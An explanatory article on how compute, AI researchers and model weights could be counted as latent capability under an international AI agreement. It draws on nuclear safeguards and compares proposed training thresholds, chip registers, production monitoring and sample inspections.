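# Counting compute, AI researchers and model weights as latent capability under verification

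## What is latent capability, and why count it?

A party has latent capability if it has not built a controlled system but has the means to build one within a foreseeable time. The idea comes from nuclear policy. A country with enrichment plants, reactors and trained engineers may have no bomb and no plan to make one, but its neighbours will still want to know how long it would need. Similarly, if rival states agreed not to build some dangerous kind of AI system, each would want to know how close the other was to building it, and would look at the other's AI chips, skilled researchers and trained models. No such agreement appears to be in force, but nuclear inspectors have been counting the ingredients of bombs for more than fifty years, and much of the vocabulary for latent capability in AI comes from them.

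### Nuclear latency

In a talk at UCLA, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann used the term "latent nuclear powers" for countries that could make nuclear weapons but have so far chosen not to. His example was Japan, which has a large nuclear energy industry.

To find out how common such countries are, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, built a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants covering 1939 to 2012. Enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Version 1.2, available as the table *nl_1.2_df*, has 253 rows and includes laboratory-scale sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the reason to look at material rather than bomb designs is that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step, while designing and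 assembling the device is relatively simple.

Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 31 countries had developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs and that only 10 of them went on to acquire arsenals. According to Sverre Lodgaard's review, Fuhrmann's later book distinguishes partial latency, where a country can produce grams of fissile material in a laboratory, from full latency, where it can produce enough for at least one bomb. By that count, thirteen countries reached partial latency, ten reached full latency and another ten armed themselves. The total of 33 is close to the earlier 31. It matters more whether the thirteen count as latent nuclear powers, which depends on the analyst's definition and can't be settled by inspection.

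The same figures support an objection to counting capacity. About two thirds of the states that could have built a bomb did not, so capacity is a poor guide to intention. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary by Alvin Chew of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, makes this point using Japan as its example, and concludes that reducing a state's desire for weapons matters more than limiting its latency. That may be right as policy, but it is weaker as an argument against counting, because a government can change its mind much faster than it can build an enrichment industry. Rivals can use a count to judge how bad a change of mind could be. States may also want the capacity itself, because Fuhrmann and Tkach report preliminary evidence that latency makes a country less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute.

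### How much material, and how fast

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites in countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that a state could make one explosive device. The figure allows for material lost in processing, so it differs from critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For uranium below 20 per cent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten tonnes of natural uranium.

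The amount of material is not enough to decide how often to inspect, so the IAEA also estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate conservatively assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. It excludes the time needed for transport and final assembly. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary also gave detection goals, which were target times for noticing that a state had abruptly removed a significant quantity. These goals applied to countries where the agency had not been able to conclude that there was no undeclared nuclear material.

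| Material | Conversion time (2022 edition) | Detection goal (2001 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as compounds, fresh mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals track the conversion times except in the first row. A state holding plutonium metal could finish weapon components in ten days, so an inspector on a monthly schedule might arrive too late. For material that close to a weapon, inspection can deter but cannot guarantee much warning. Inspectors also take samples rather than measure everything. In 2001 the IAEA planned its sampling for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion where it wanted a high probability of detection, and a 20 per cent chance where it accepted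 a low one.

Breakout time is the time a party would need to turn latent capability into the prohibited system once it decides to. Nuclear analysts often count only the time needed to get enough material for one bomb. RSIS, for instance, defines breakout time as the time a country would need to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 enriched to 90 per cent, given its declared stock of enriched uranium and the capacity of its plants. The best-known use of the idea is the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran, six other countries and the European Union. It limited enrichment to keep Iran's breakout time at one year, so that governments would have time to resolve a crisis by diplomacy. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and its breakout time fell below a year.

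Even under the agreement, the other parties could not have counted on a full year of warning. Warning time is the part of breakout time that remains after a violation is detected. If detection had taken three months, nine months would have remained.

### What a treaty can verify

Nuclear agreements have required inspectors to check quite different things. The arms limitation treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited finished weapons, namely missiles, bombers or deployed warheads. Each side checked the other's numbers, at first only with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. Later treaties added inspectors on the ground.

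The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their capacity to build them. Member states report how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the IAEA verifies the reports.

Knowing an owner's capacity does not show how the owner uses it. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, rearranged, for a bomb. The IAEA calls undeclared production at a declared site "misuse", as when a reactor under safeguards secretly makes plutonium. A complete list of reactors would not reveal this, so an inspector has to know what happens inside them. The test ban treaties are an extreme case, because only use is verified. About 300 sensor stations around the world listen for nuclear explosions and sample the air for traces of them, and nobody counts warheads or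 uranium to verify these treaties.

When an agreement relies on counting, a party usually starts by declaring what it holds or does. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it includes everything the party should have declared. They can test correctness by visiting the listed sites with a scale and a radiation detector, but to test completeness they have to look for sites that aren't listed.

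The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting the country. The agency responded in 1993 with a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. That led in 1997 to a model Additional Protocol, under which states supply more information and inspectors can go to many more places. In 1999 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It still offers "credible" rather than absolute assurance.

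Declarations are useful even from a party that lies. Baker points out that a single visit can disprove a false list of sites and quantities, while a false total is hard to disprove. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure and detected each of the few serious violations known to have been attempted under them. This record is encouraging, but the sample is small and excludes any violation that nobody discovered.

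### Making a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights, which start out close to random. During training, a computer feeds the model pieces of text or other data, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After trillions of such predictions, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world. Developers then train it further on tasks and on feedback about its answers. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

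Both need compute, the computing capacity that AI work consumes. Compute comes from AI chips, processors designed or mainly used for training and running large models. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and chip makers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. For a simple model design, engineers estimate the compute for the main phase of training with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of pieces of text)

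Models are trained on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, might deliver 40 per cent of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips would finish training in about 17 days, and one thousand would take nearly six months. The number of chips a state has therefore determines how fast it can train, but how much it can train also depends on how long it has. This is why a treaty might limit the number of chips, the number of operations, or both.

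Researchers design the model, prepare the data, and keep thousands of chips working on one calculation without the run failing. Over time, they also improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same level of capability with less compute. If they halved the compute that the model above requires, the ten thousand chips would need nine days instead of 17.

Model weights store the result of training. A party that has them and the code to run them has a working model without the expense of training one from scratch. It can use the model at once, or train it a little further for a new purpose at a fraction of the original cost. Weights can therefore be either the prohibited system itself or an unfinished component from which a party could make it, which makes them hard to classify. Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights.

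### How AI inputs differ from fissile material

Plutonium and enriched uranium are good targets for inspection because both are rare and give off radiation, and a bomb needs one or the other. Chips are the closest equivalent among the inputs to AI. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues for starting with them. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute, which had doubled about every six months for a decade. The chips sit in large data centres that are hard to overlook. Their capacity can be measured, and access to them can be restricted. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

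The resemblance to uranium has limits. AI chips are in ordinary commercial use on a vast scale, though uranium has civilian uses too, so this is a difference of degree. Training does not use up chips the way a reactor uses up its fuel, so a chip that trains a model today can serve paying customers tomorrow. Compute also cannot be stored. An idle hour on a chip is lost, and the only way to save compute is to use it for training and keep the weights. An inspector who counted chips but ignored weights would therefore underestimate the capability of a state that had already done its training.

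The units are also less stable. The significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kilograms, is based on physics and will mean the same thing in twenty years, whereas the number of FLOP needed to produce a dangerous model keeps falling as algorithms become more efficient. A state could keep its stock of chips constant for five years, declare every chip truthfully, and still shorten its breakout time through research alone. Baker therefore suggests that any compute threshold, an amount above which an activity needs approval, should change as efficiency improves.

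People are harder to account for than chips. Inspectors can seal plutonium in a container and monitor it with a camera, but researchers change employers and countries, and they can teach others without losing what they know. New researchers also finish their training each year. A list of names would start to go out of date as soon as a government handed it over, and it would not show which of them could direct a large training run.

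Model weights can't be accounted for the way nuclear material is. Nuclear accounting relies on the shortfall left when plutonium is removed from a store, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The weights of the hypothetical model above, at two bytes each, would take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could confirm that a declared copy exists, but they would have great difficulty showing that there are no others.

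Cold War negotiators often found the finished weapon easier to count than the means of making it, because a missile silo is visible from orbit. In AI the finished product is a file, so much more depends on counting the means of making it. Baker was cautiously optimistic in 2023 that this is feasible, judging that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have managed. That judgement covers training on large numbers of specialised chips, but not researchers or weights that already exist.

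### "AI latency" in Europe

The nuclear term has recently entered the AI debate with a more favourable meaning. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, an essay for the website Lawfare, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue that Europe cannot afford to compete with the leading American and Chinese developers and should aim instead for "AI latency", the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly if a crisis cut off access to the best foreign ones. They cite an estimate that a fully independent European technology industry would cost $300 billion and take a decade to build. Their nuclear precedent is Japan, which has stayed formally non-nuclear while accumulating separated plutonium and the industry to use it.

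The proposal has five elements. Europe would run a flagship programme to adapt open-weight models and distil them (train smaller models on the output of larger ones). It would invest in shared computing and datasets, and build a pool of people who know the whole process. Governments would practise switching from one supplier's model to another's. The participating countries would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, to avoid arguing about it during one.

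This list includes chips, skilled people and weights as things a state ought to acquire. Ward-Jackson and McBride want this capacity for the sake of resilience and do not propose using it to break any agreement. But an inspector would find the same data centres and staff whether a government had assembled them as insurance or as preparation for a breakout. The essay also gives no figure for "quickly", or for how many chips and engineers would be enough. That vagueness may be acceptable to a government that wants insurance, but the parties to a treaty limiting latent capability would have to agree on the numbers before anyone could check them.

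## What have the main proposals said should be counted?

Several groups have drafted AI agreements that include specific numbers, most of which limit the compute used to train one model. The strictest of these limits is a thousand times lower than the loosest. In these drafts, counting chips is usually a way to enforce a limit on training. Few would limit the number of chips, although a party's stock of chips largely determines how fast it could break out of the agreement.

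### A treaty built around training limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California proposes the strictest limits. It wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council, and other states would join over time. Scher and colleagues argue that the halt has to reach every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would likely gain a couple of years.

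The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval and the coalition would monitor the run. Smaller runs would be free of controls. To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and gather them into monitored facilities, track new chips from the factory onward, and check what all of them are being used for. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

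Scher and colleagues set the training limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. The treaty would prohibit training new models on the scale of some already in wide use. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could weaken the treaty.

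### A thousandfold disagreement

Three other proposals give a figure above which training would be illegal: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, all in their 2025 versions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) collected the limits from all four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper for the Existential Risk Observatory. The table below gives these limits. The numbers of H100s in brackets are conversions at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

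| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Not set | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
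| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

In the range below the ban, Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would require developers to apply for a licence, while Scher and colleagues would have the coalition approve and monitor the work. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a single limit. The proposals differ enough that training a model like DeepSeek-R1 today would be illegal under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, but legal under the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose and below the level at which Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre would require a training licence.

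A cluster's speed determines how long it would take to reach a training limit. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the most that Miotti and colleagues would allow, would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would constrain a single cluster long before the training limit did. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, a cluster of 16 H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster that small is therefore a minor threat by itself, but it should be monitored because a party could combine it with others.

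The number of chips needed to break a training limit in a given time rises in proportion to the limit. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, a developer with 100 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine and a half months, while reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in that time would take 100,000. A hundred H100s draw roughly 100 kilowatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide were larger than that. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 100 megawatts. According to the same estimate, only 335 to 1,325 data centres exceeded even 10 megawatts.

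These figures include data centres of every kind, many without any AI chips, and the industry has grown since 2023. They roughly indicate how many buildings inspectors might have to consider, but not how many developers there are. Still, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would mostly affect governments and the largest technology companies, while a limit of 10²⁴ would also affect universities, smaller firms and many countries. Inspectors would also have more work under a low limit, because small sites are much harder to find.

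The higher limits would be easier to enforce, but they may be too high. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP turned out to be dangerous, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would still allow a licensed party to build it. Koopmanschap and Barten, like Baker, think that any threshold would have to change as algorithms improve, and they add that the same compute will fit into smaller facilities. A treaty that at first covered a few large sites might later have to cover thousands.

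None of the training limits in the table restricts latent capability directly. A state with a million H100s could obey all of them and still have enough chips to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. Even the limit of 10,000 H100s in *A Narrow Path* would allow a hundred separate clusters of that size, unless another rule prevented it. To lengthen breakout time, an agreement would have to reduce the stock of chips, slow its growth, or make the chips difficult to divert to a prohibited run.

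### Many proposals for tracking chips, few for tracking people

Koopmanschap and Barten also compared the verification measures in eight proposals. Four are in the table, and the other four are papers that describe ways to check an agreement but don't set a threshold. Those papers are by Wasil and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025), Scher and Thiergart (2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*), and Harack and colleagues (2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*).

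| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Register of where chips are | 7 |
| Inspectors on site | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Reports on how compute is used | 5 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Approval before training | 4 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 4 |
| Caps on chip production | 2 |
| Monitoring of researchers' employment | 2 |

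The one proposal without a register of chip locations, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would track chip production, so all eight would follow chips in some way. Tracking production covers chips as they leave the factory, while a register can also cover the millions that customers already have. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter monitoring through declarations when a country joins, which leaves inspectors to look for any it did not declare.

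Of the eight proposals, only those by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap chip production. Under the other six, a party's latent capability could keep growing even if every chip were correctly registered. That growth may be acceptable if the aim is to detect forbidden training, but over time it would shorten the warning a count could give.

Two proposals also include monitoring researchers' employment, but Aaron Scher is the first author of both, so this looks more like one group's idea than agreement between independent groups. One of them, by Scher and Thiergart, catalogues up to a hundred measures, so inclusion is a fairly weak endorsement. But counting only these two proposals understates the interest in people. Harack and colleagues have sections on personnel controls and on claims that inspectors could check if they had access to staff. Half of the proposals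 include interviews or human intelligence, though Koopmanschap and Barten classify these as ways of finding hidden chips. None of these other measures would let a rival count a state's skilled researchers.

The tally shows whether a proposal mentions a measure, not how much the proposal depends on it. The choice of proposals also favours hardware, because Koopmanschap and Barten studied agreements that rely on controlling chips and left out those without detailed verification measures.

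In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence instead of an agreed training limit. A state that made a bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The three also want governments to track high-end AI chips, just as they track fissile material, to keep the chips from terrorists and other dangerous users. A register of chips can therefore be useful to governments that have no treaty with each other.

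### Plan A

The most ambitious recent proposal, *AI 2040*, would let the stock of chips grow. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls the scheme Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do.

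Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the two governments would bring the chips under control. They begin with new chips. Only a few companies can design or make these, so the governments place auditors in the factories and order the companies to supply licensed customers. They then trace the existing chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest. Finally, they move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres ("whitesites"), where each side can audit the other's activity. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

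Once this system is in place, companies train more capable models at the whitesites from the early 2030s, below a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same pace. In the middle of the decade they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and use the models to work on making more advanced AI safe. Development resumes when the two governments are confident of the results, around 2040 in the story. The full delay is much longer than the pause of a couple of years described in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, because the AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

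Plan A counts chips to know where they are and caps what the models can do. Inspectors can check a list of chips by visiting a building, but to enforce the cap they have to test models and agree on what the tests show. The growing stock of chips also increases each side's latent capability. One commenter on the launch announcement preferred a version that restricts the supply of compute and puts less effort into holding back algorithms, and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Plan A relies partly on a threat to address the danger of breakout. Its scenario includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which implies that each side could destroy the other's data centres.

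Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and attributes the figure to a supplement on covert projects. The figure should be treated as unverified. Alexander applies it first to all existing chips and then to China's chips alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, including 1.12 million attributed to China. If 1.5 per cent of the world's chips were missing and China had all of them, China would have about 300,000 missing chips, equal to more than a quarter of its attributed total. If only 1.5 per cent of China's chips were missing, there would be about 17,000.

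Friedman gives a slightly different number in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, writing that the plan calls for declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track. If so, Alexander's estimate that the equipment would take one or two years is optimistic. According to an August 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Under that order, an American register of chips could exist before any treaty.

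### What the proposals do about weights

Training limits leave a gap, because a party can start from an already trained model. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would let people keep using existing models, some of which took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that it also bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. The ban restricts what a party may do to a set of weights, and it doesn't require inspectors to know how many copies exist. A monitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about six months to reach that limit.

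Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any change that makes an existing model more capable, however much compute it uses. This avoids having to choose a compute threshold, but a regulator would have to judge which changes qualify. Koopmanschap and Barten list no separate limit on further training in the proposals by Aguirre or by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

Plan A relies on keeping weights where they are. In Alexander's account, the connections out of the whitesites are so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices as they come and go. *Superintelligence Strategy* also seeks to protect weights from theft. Both approaches could reduce future leaks, but neither can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

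## How would a state's AI chips be counted?

All eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would track AI chips in some way, so most agreements would need a common counting method. The parties would first have to decide which processors to include. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a treaty to designate certain processors as AI chips and ignore the rest, as US export controls already do. The parties would then need a unit for adding up different chip models, and records that inspectors could check against the chips themselves. Much of the practical experience comes from American attempts to keep advanced chips out of China. That problem is easier in one respect, because the United States only has to find out whether a chip has crossed a border.

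### Units

The simplest unit is the chip. Two inspectors counting the same room should get the same answer, but a chip count gives an obsolete processor the same weight as this year's best. Measuring in H100-equivalents corrects for this by dividing each chip's computing speed by that of an Nvidia H100.

US export rules use a related measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

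A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step in training a model, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The score includes a factor of 2 because each multiply-accumulate consists of two arithmetic operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips typically process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from doubling a chip's score by quoting its 8-bit speed.

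Chip makers usually state speed in FLOP/s, which already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so TPP is trillions of FLOP/s times the bit length. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a data-centre services company, gives the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H200 as 989.5 trillion FLOP/s, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The H100 has the same TPP, so an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. AMD's MI325X, at 1,300 trillion FLOP/s, has a TPP of 20,800 and counts as 1.31 H100-equivalents.

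Neither measure takes account of memory. A chip running a large model has to read the weights from memory again and again as it generates text, and if the memory is slow, the processor spends much of its time waiting. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second and the MI325X can read 6. If one state had 1,280 H200s and another had 1,000 MI325Xs, the answer to which had more would depend on the unit:

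| Measure | 1,280 H200s | 1,000 MI325Xs | Larger stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,280 | 1,000 | H200s |
| TPP | 20.3 million | 20.8 million | MI325Xs |
| H100-equivalents | 1,280 | 1,314 | MI325Xs |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 6,144 | 6,000 | H200s |

These differences are small because the two chips have similar designs. They can be much larger when a company designs a chip to fit under an export limit. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 per cent of the H200's TPP, but over 80 per cent of its memory bandwidth and the same interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. A state with many H20s would therefore have a low count in H100-equivalents but could still run finished models for many users. Interconnect matters most in training, when thousands of chips have to share their results after every step.

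A treaty could record several measures of each chip. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, requires exporters who want a licence for certain chips to state the chips' total processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption. A treaty register with the same figures would let analysts recalculate every state's total if a new kind of AI system made memory more important. H100-equivalents are convenient for comparing states, but inspectors would do better to count the chips of each model first and convert the counts afterwards, because a combined total could hide a shortage of one chip model behind a surplus of another.

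### A balance sheet for chips

Nuclear inspectors compare the material that a plant's books say it should have with the material they find. The equivalent for chips would be:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − stock found = chips unaccounted for

A state's accounts for one year might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
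| Production | + 50,000 |
| Imports | + 300,000 |
| Exports | − 20,000 |
| Retirements | − 80,000 |
| Expected stock | 1,250,000 |
| Stock found | − 1,235,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 15,000 |

The gap is 1.2 per cent of the expected stock. If the missing chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about two days. They would need more than five years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP at which *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban training. The same gap could therefore be much more serious under the treaty than under the other two proposals.

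Plants that process plutonium as powder or liquid almost always report some discrepancy, because material sticks to pipes and no instrument is exact. Chips come in whole units, so a perfect register would account for every one, but some would be in transit on the closing date, and owners would throw away failed ones without telling anyone. Inspectors with a list of serial numbers could at least identify the missing chips and ask about each one.

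The opening stock is the weakest entry in the accounts. If a state left some chips out at the start and never added them, the accounts could still balance every year. Estimating how many chips might be missing is a separate problem. A state could also abuse retirements, since a chip that its owner has written off may still work, so inspectors would want to watch it being destroyed.

The parties also need a rule for assigning chips to states. Suppose a Chinese company rents American-designed chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by a Singaporean firm. A count by location would assign the chips to Malaysia, a count by ownership to Singapore, and a count by use to China. American export controls now use all of these tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, requires exporters to have a licence to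 ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. It also covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had already confirmed in May that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever they are.

Location is probably the best starting point for counting latent capability. A government can take over the chips on its own territory, whereas it could lose access to rented chips abroad as soon as its rivals became suspicious. But a company could train a model on rented chips and bring the weights home, so a register should also record the chips' main users.

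### Watching production

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips and their supply chain than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and hidden sites may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, which makes a single huge building a less reliable sign of large-scale training.

A foundry prints the chip's logic circuits on a silicon wafer. Another company makes high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory chips. A packaging plant then joins the logic and the memory so closely that data can move between them at terabytes per second. TSMC, the dominant maker of advanced logic, also does much of this packaging, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a fairly small number of plants could therefore see most new AI chips before anyone sold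 them.

Inspectors could also check one stage of production against another. Each H200 contains 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. If a packaging plant received 141 million gigabytes of this memory in a year, the plant could have made at most a million H200s, and fewer after defects. If it reported 700,000 finished chips, inspectors would ask to see the rejects and the unused memory.

Companies have some experience tracking their own products this closely. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, employees used to watch a production run at the factory, travel with the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to do for millions of chips.

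Governments have also started to use the factories as checkpoints. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packaging companies new procedures for checking whose chips they were making. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the November rule, explains that these companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the presumption is overcome in another way. The November rule removed some of those other ways. A treaty could settle doubtful cases similarly, by counting an advanced chip as an AI chip until its maker showed otherwise.

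Monitoring production has two limits. First, American rules reach only as far as American technology and law, so a treaty would need its own inspectors in China, where SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei. Second, a factory count doesn't show where the chips go. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that in March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

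### Registering and identifying chips

To follow chips after they leave the factory, the parties would need a register of each chip's serial number, model, owner and location. Manufacturers would supply shipment records, and owners would report every sale, move and failure. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests combining a central register with remote location checks.

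A register will be wrong if owners report late, carelessly or dishonestly, or if the named buyer is a front for someone else. Inspectors can compare the seller's report of a sale with the buyer's and follow up any shipment that appears in only one of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends that exporters also search corporate filings for hidden owners. This can identify a front before a sale, but it cannot show what the customer does afterwards.

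Inspectors also need to know that the chip in front of them is the one in the register. A printed serial number is fairly easy to copy, but manufacturers can also store a secret cryptographic key in each chip. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. This test confirms only that the responding device holds the right key, so another device could pass if someone extracted the key from the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem for remote checks, and they expect chips to need better protection against tampering before a state could rely on such checks to monitor a rival.

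### Inspecting a sample

Visiting data centres and counting the chips requires no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately if governments let them in. They would not need to look at every chip. They could pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If a share *p* of the declared chips is missing and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

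1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

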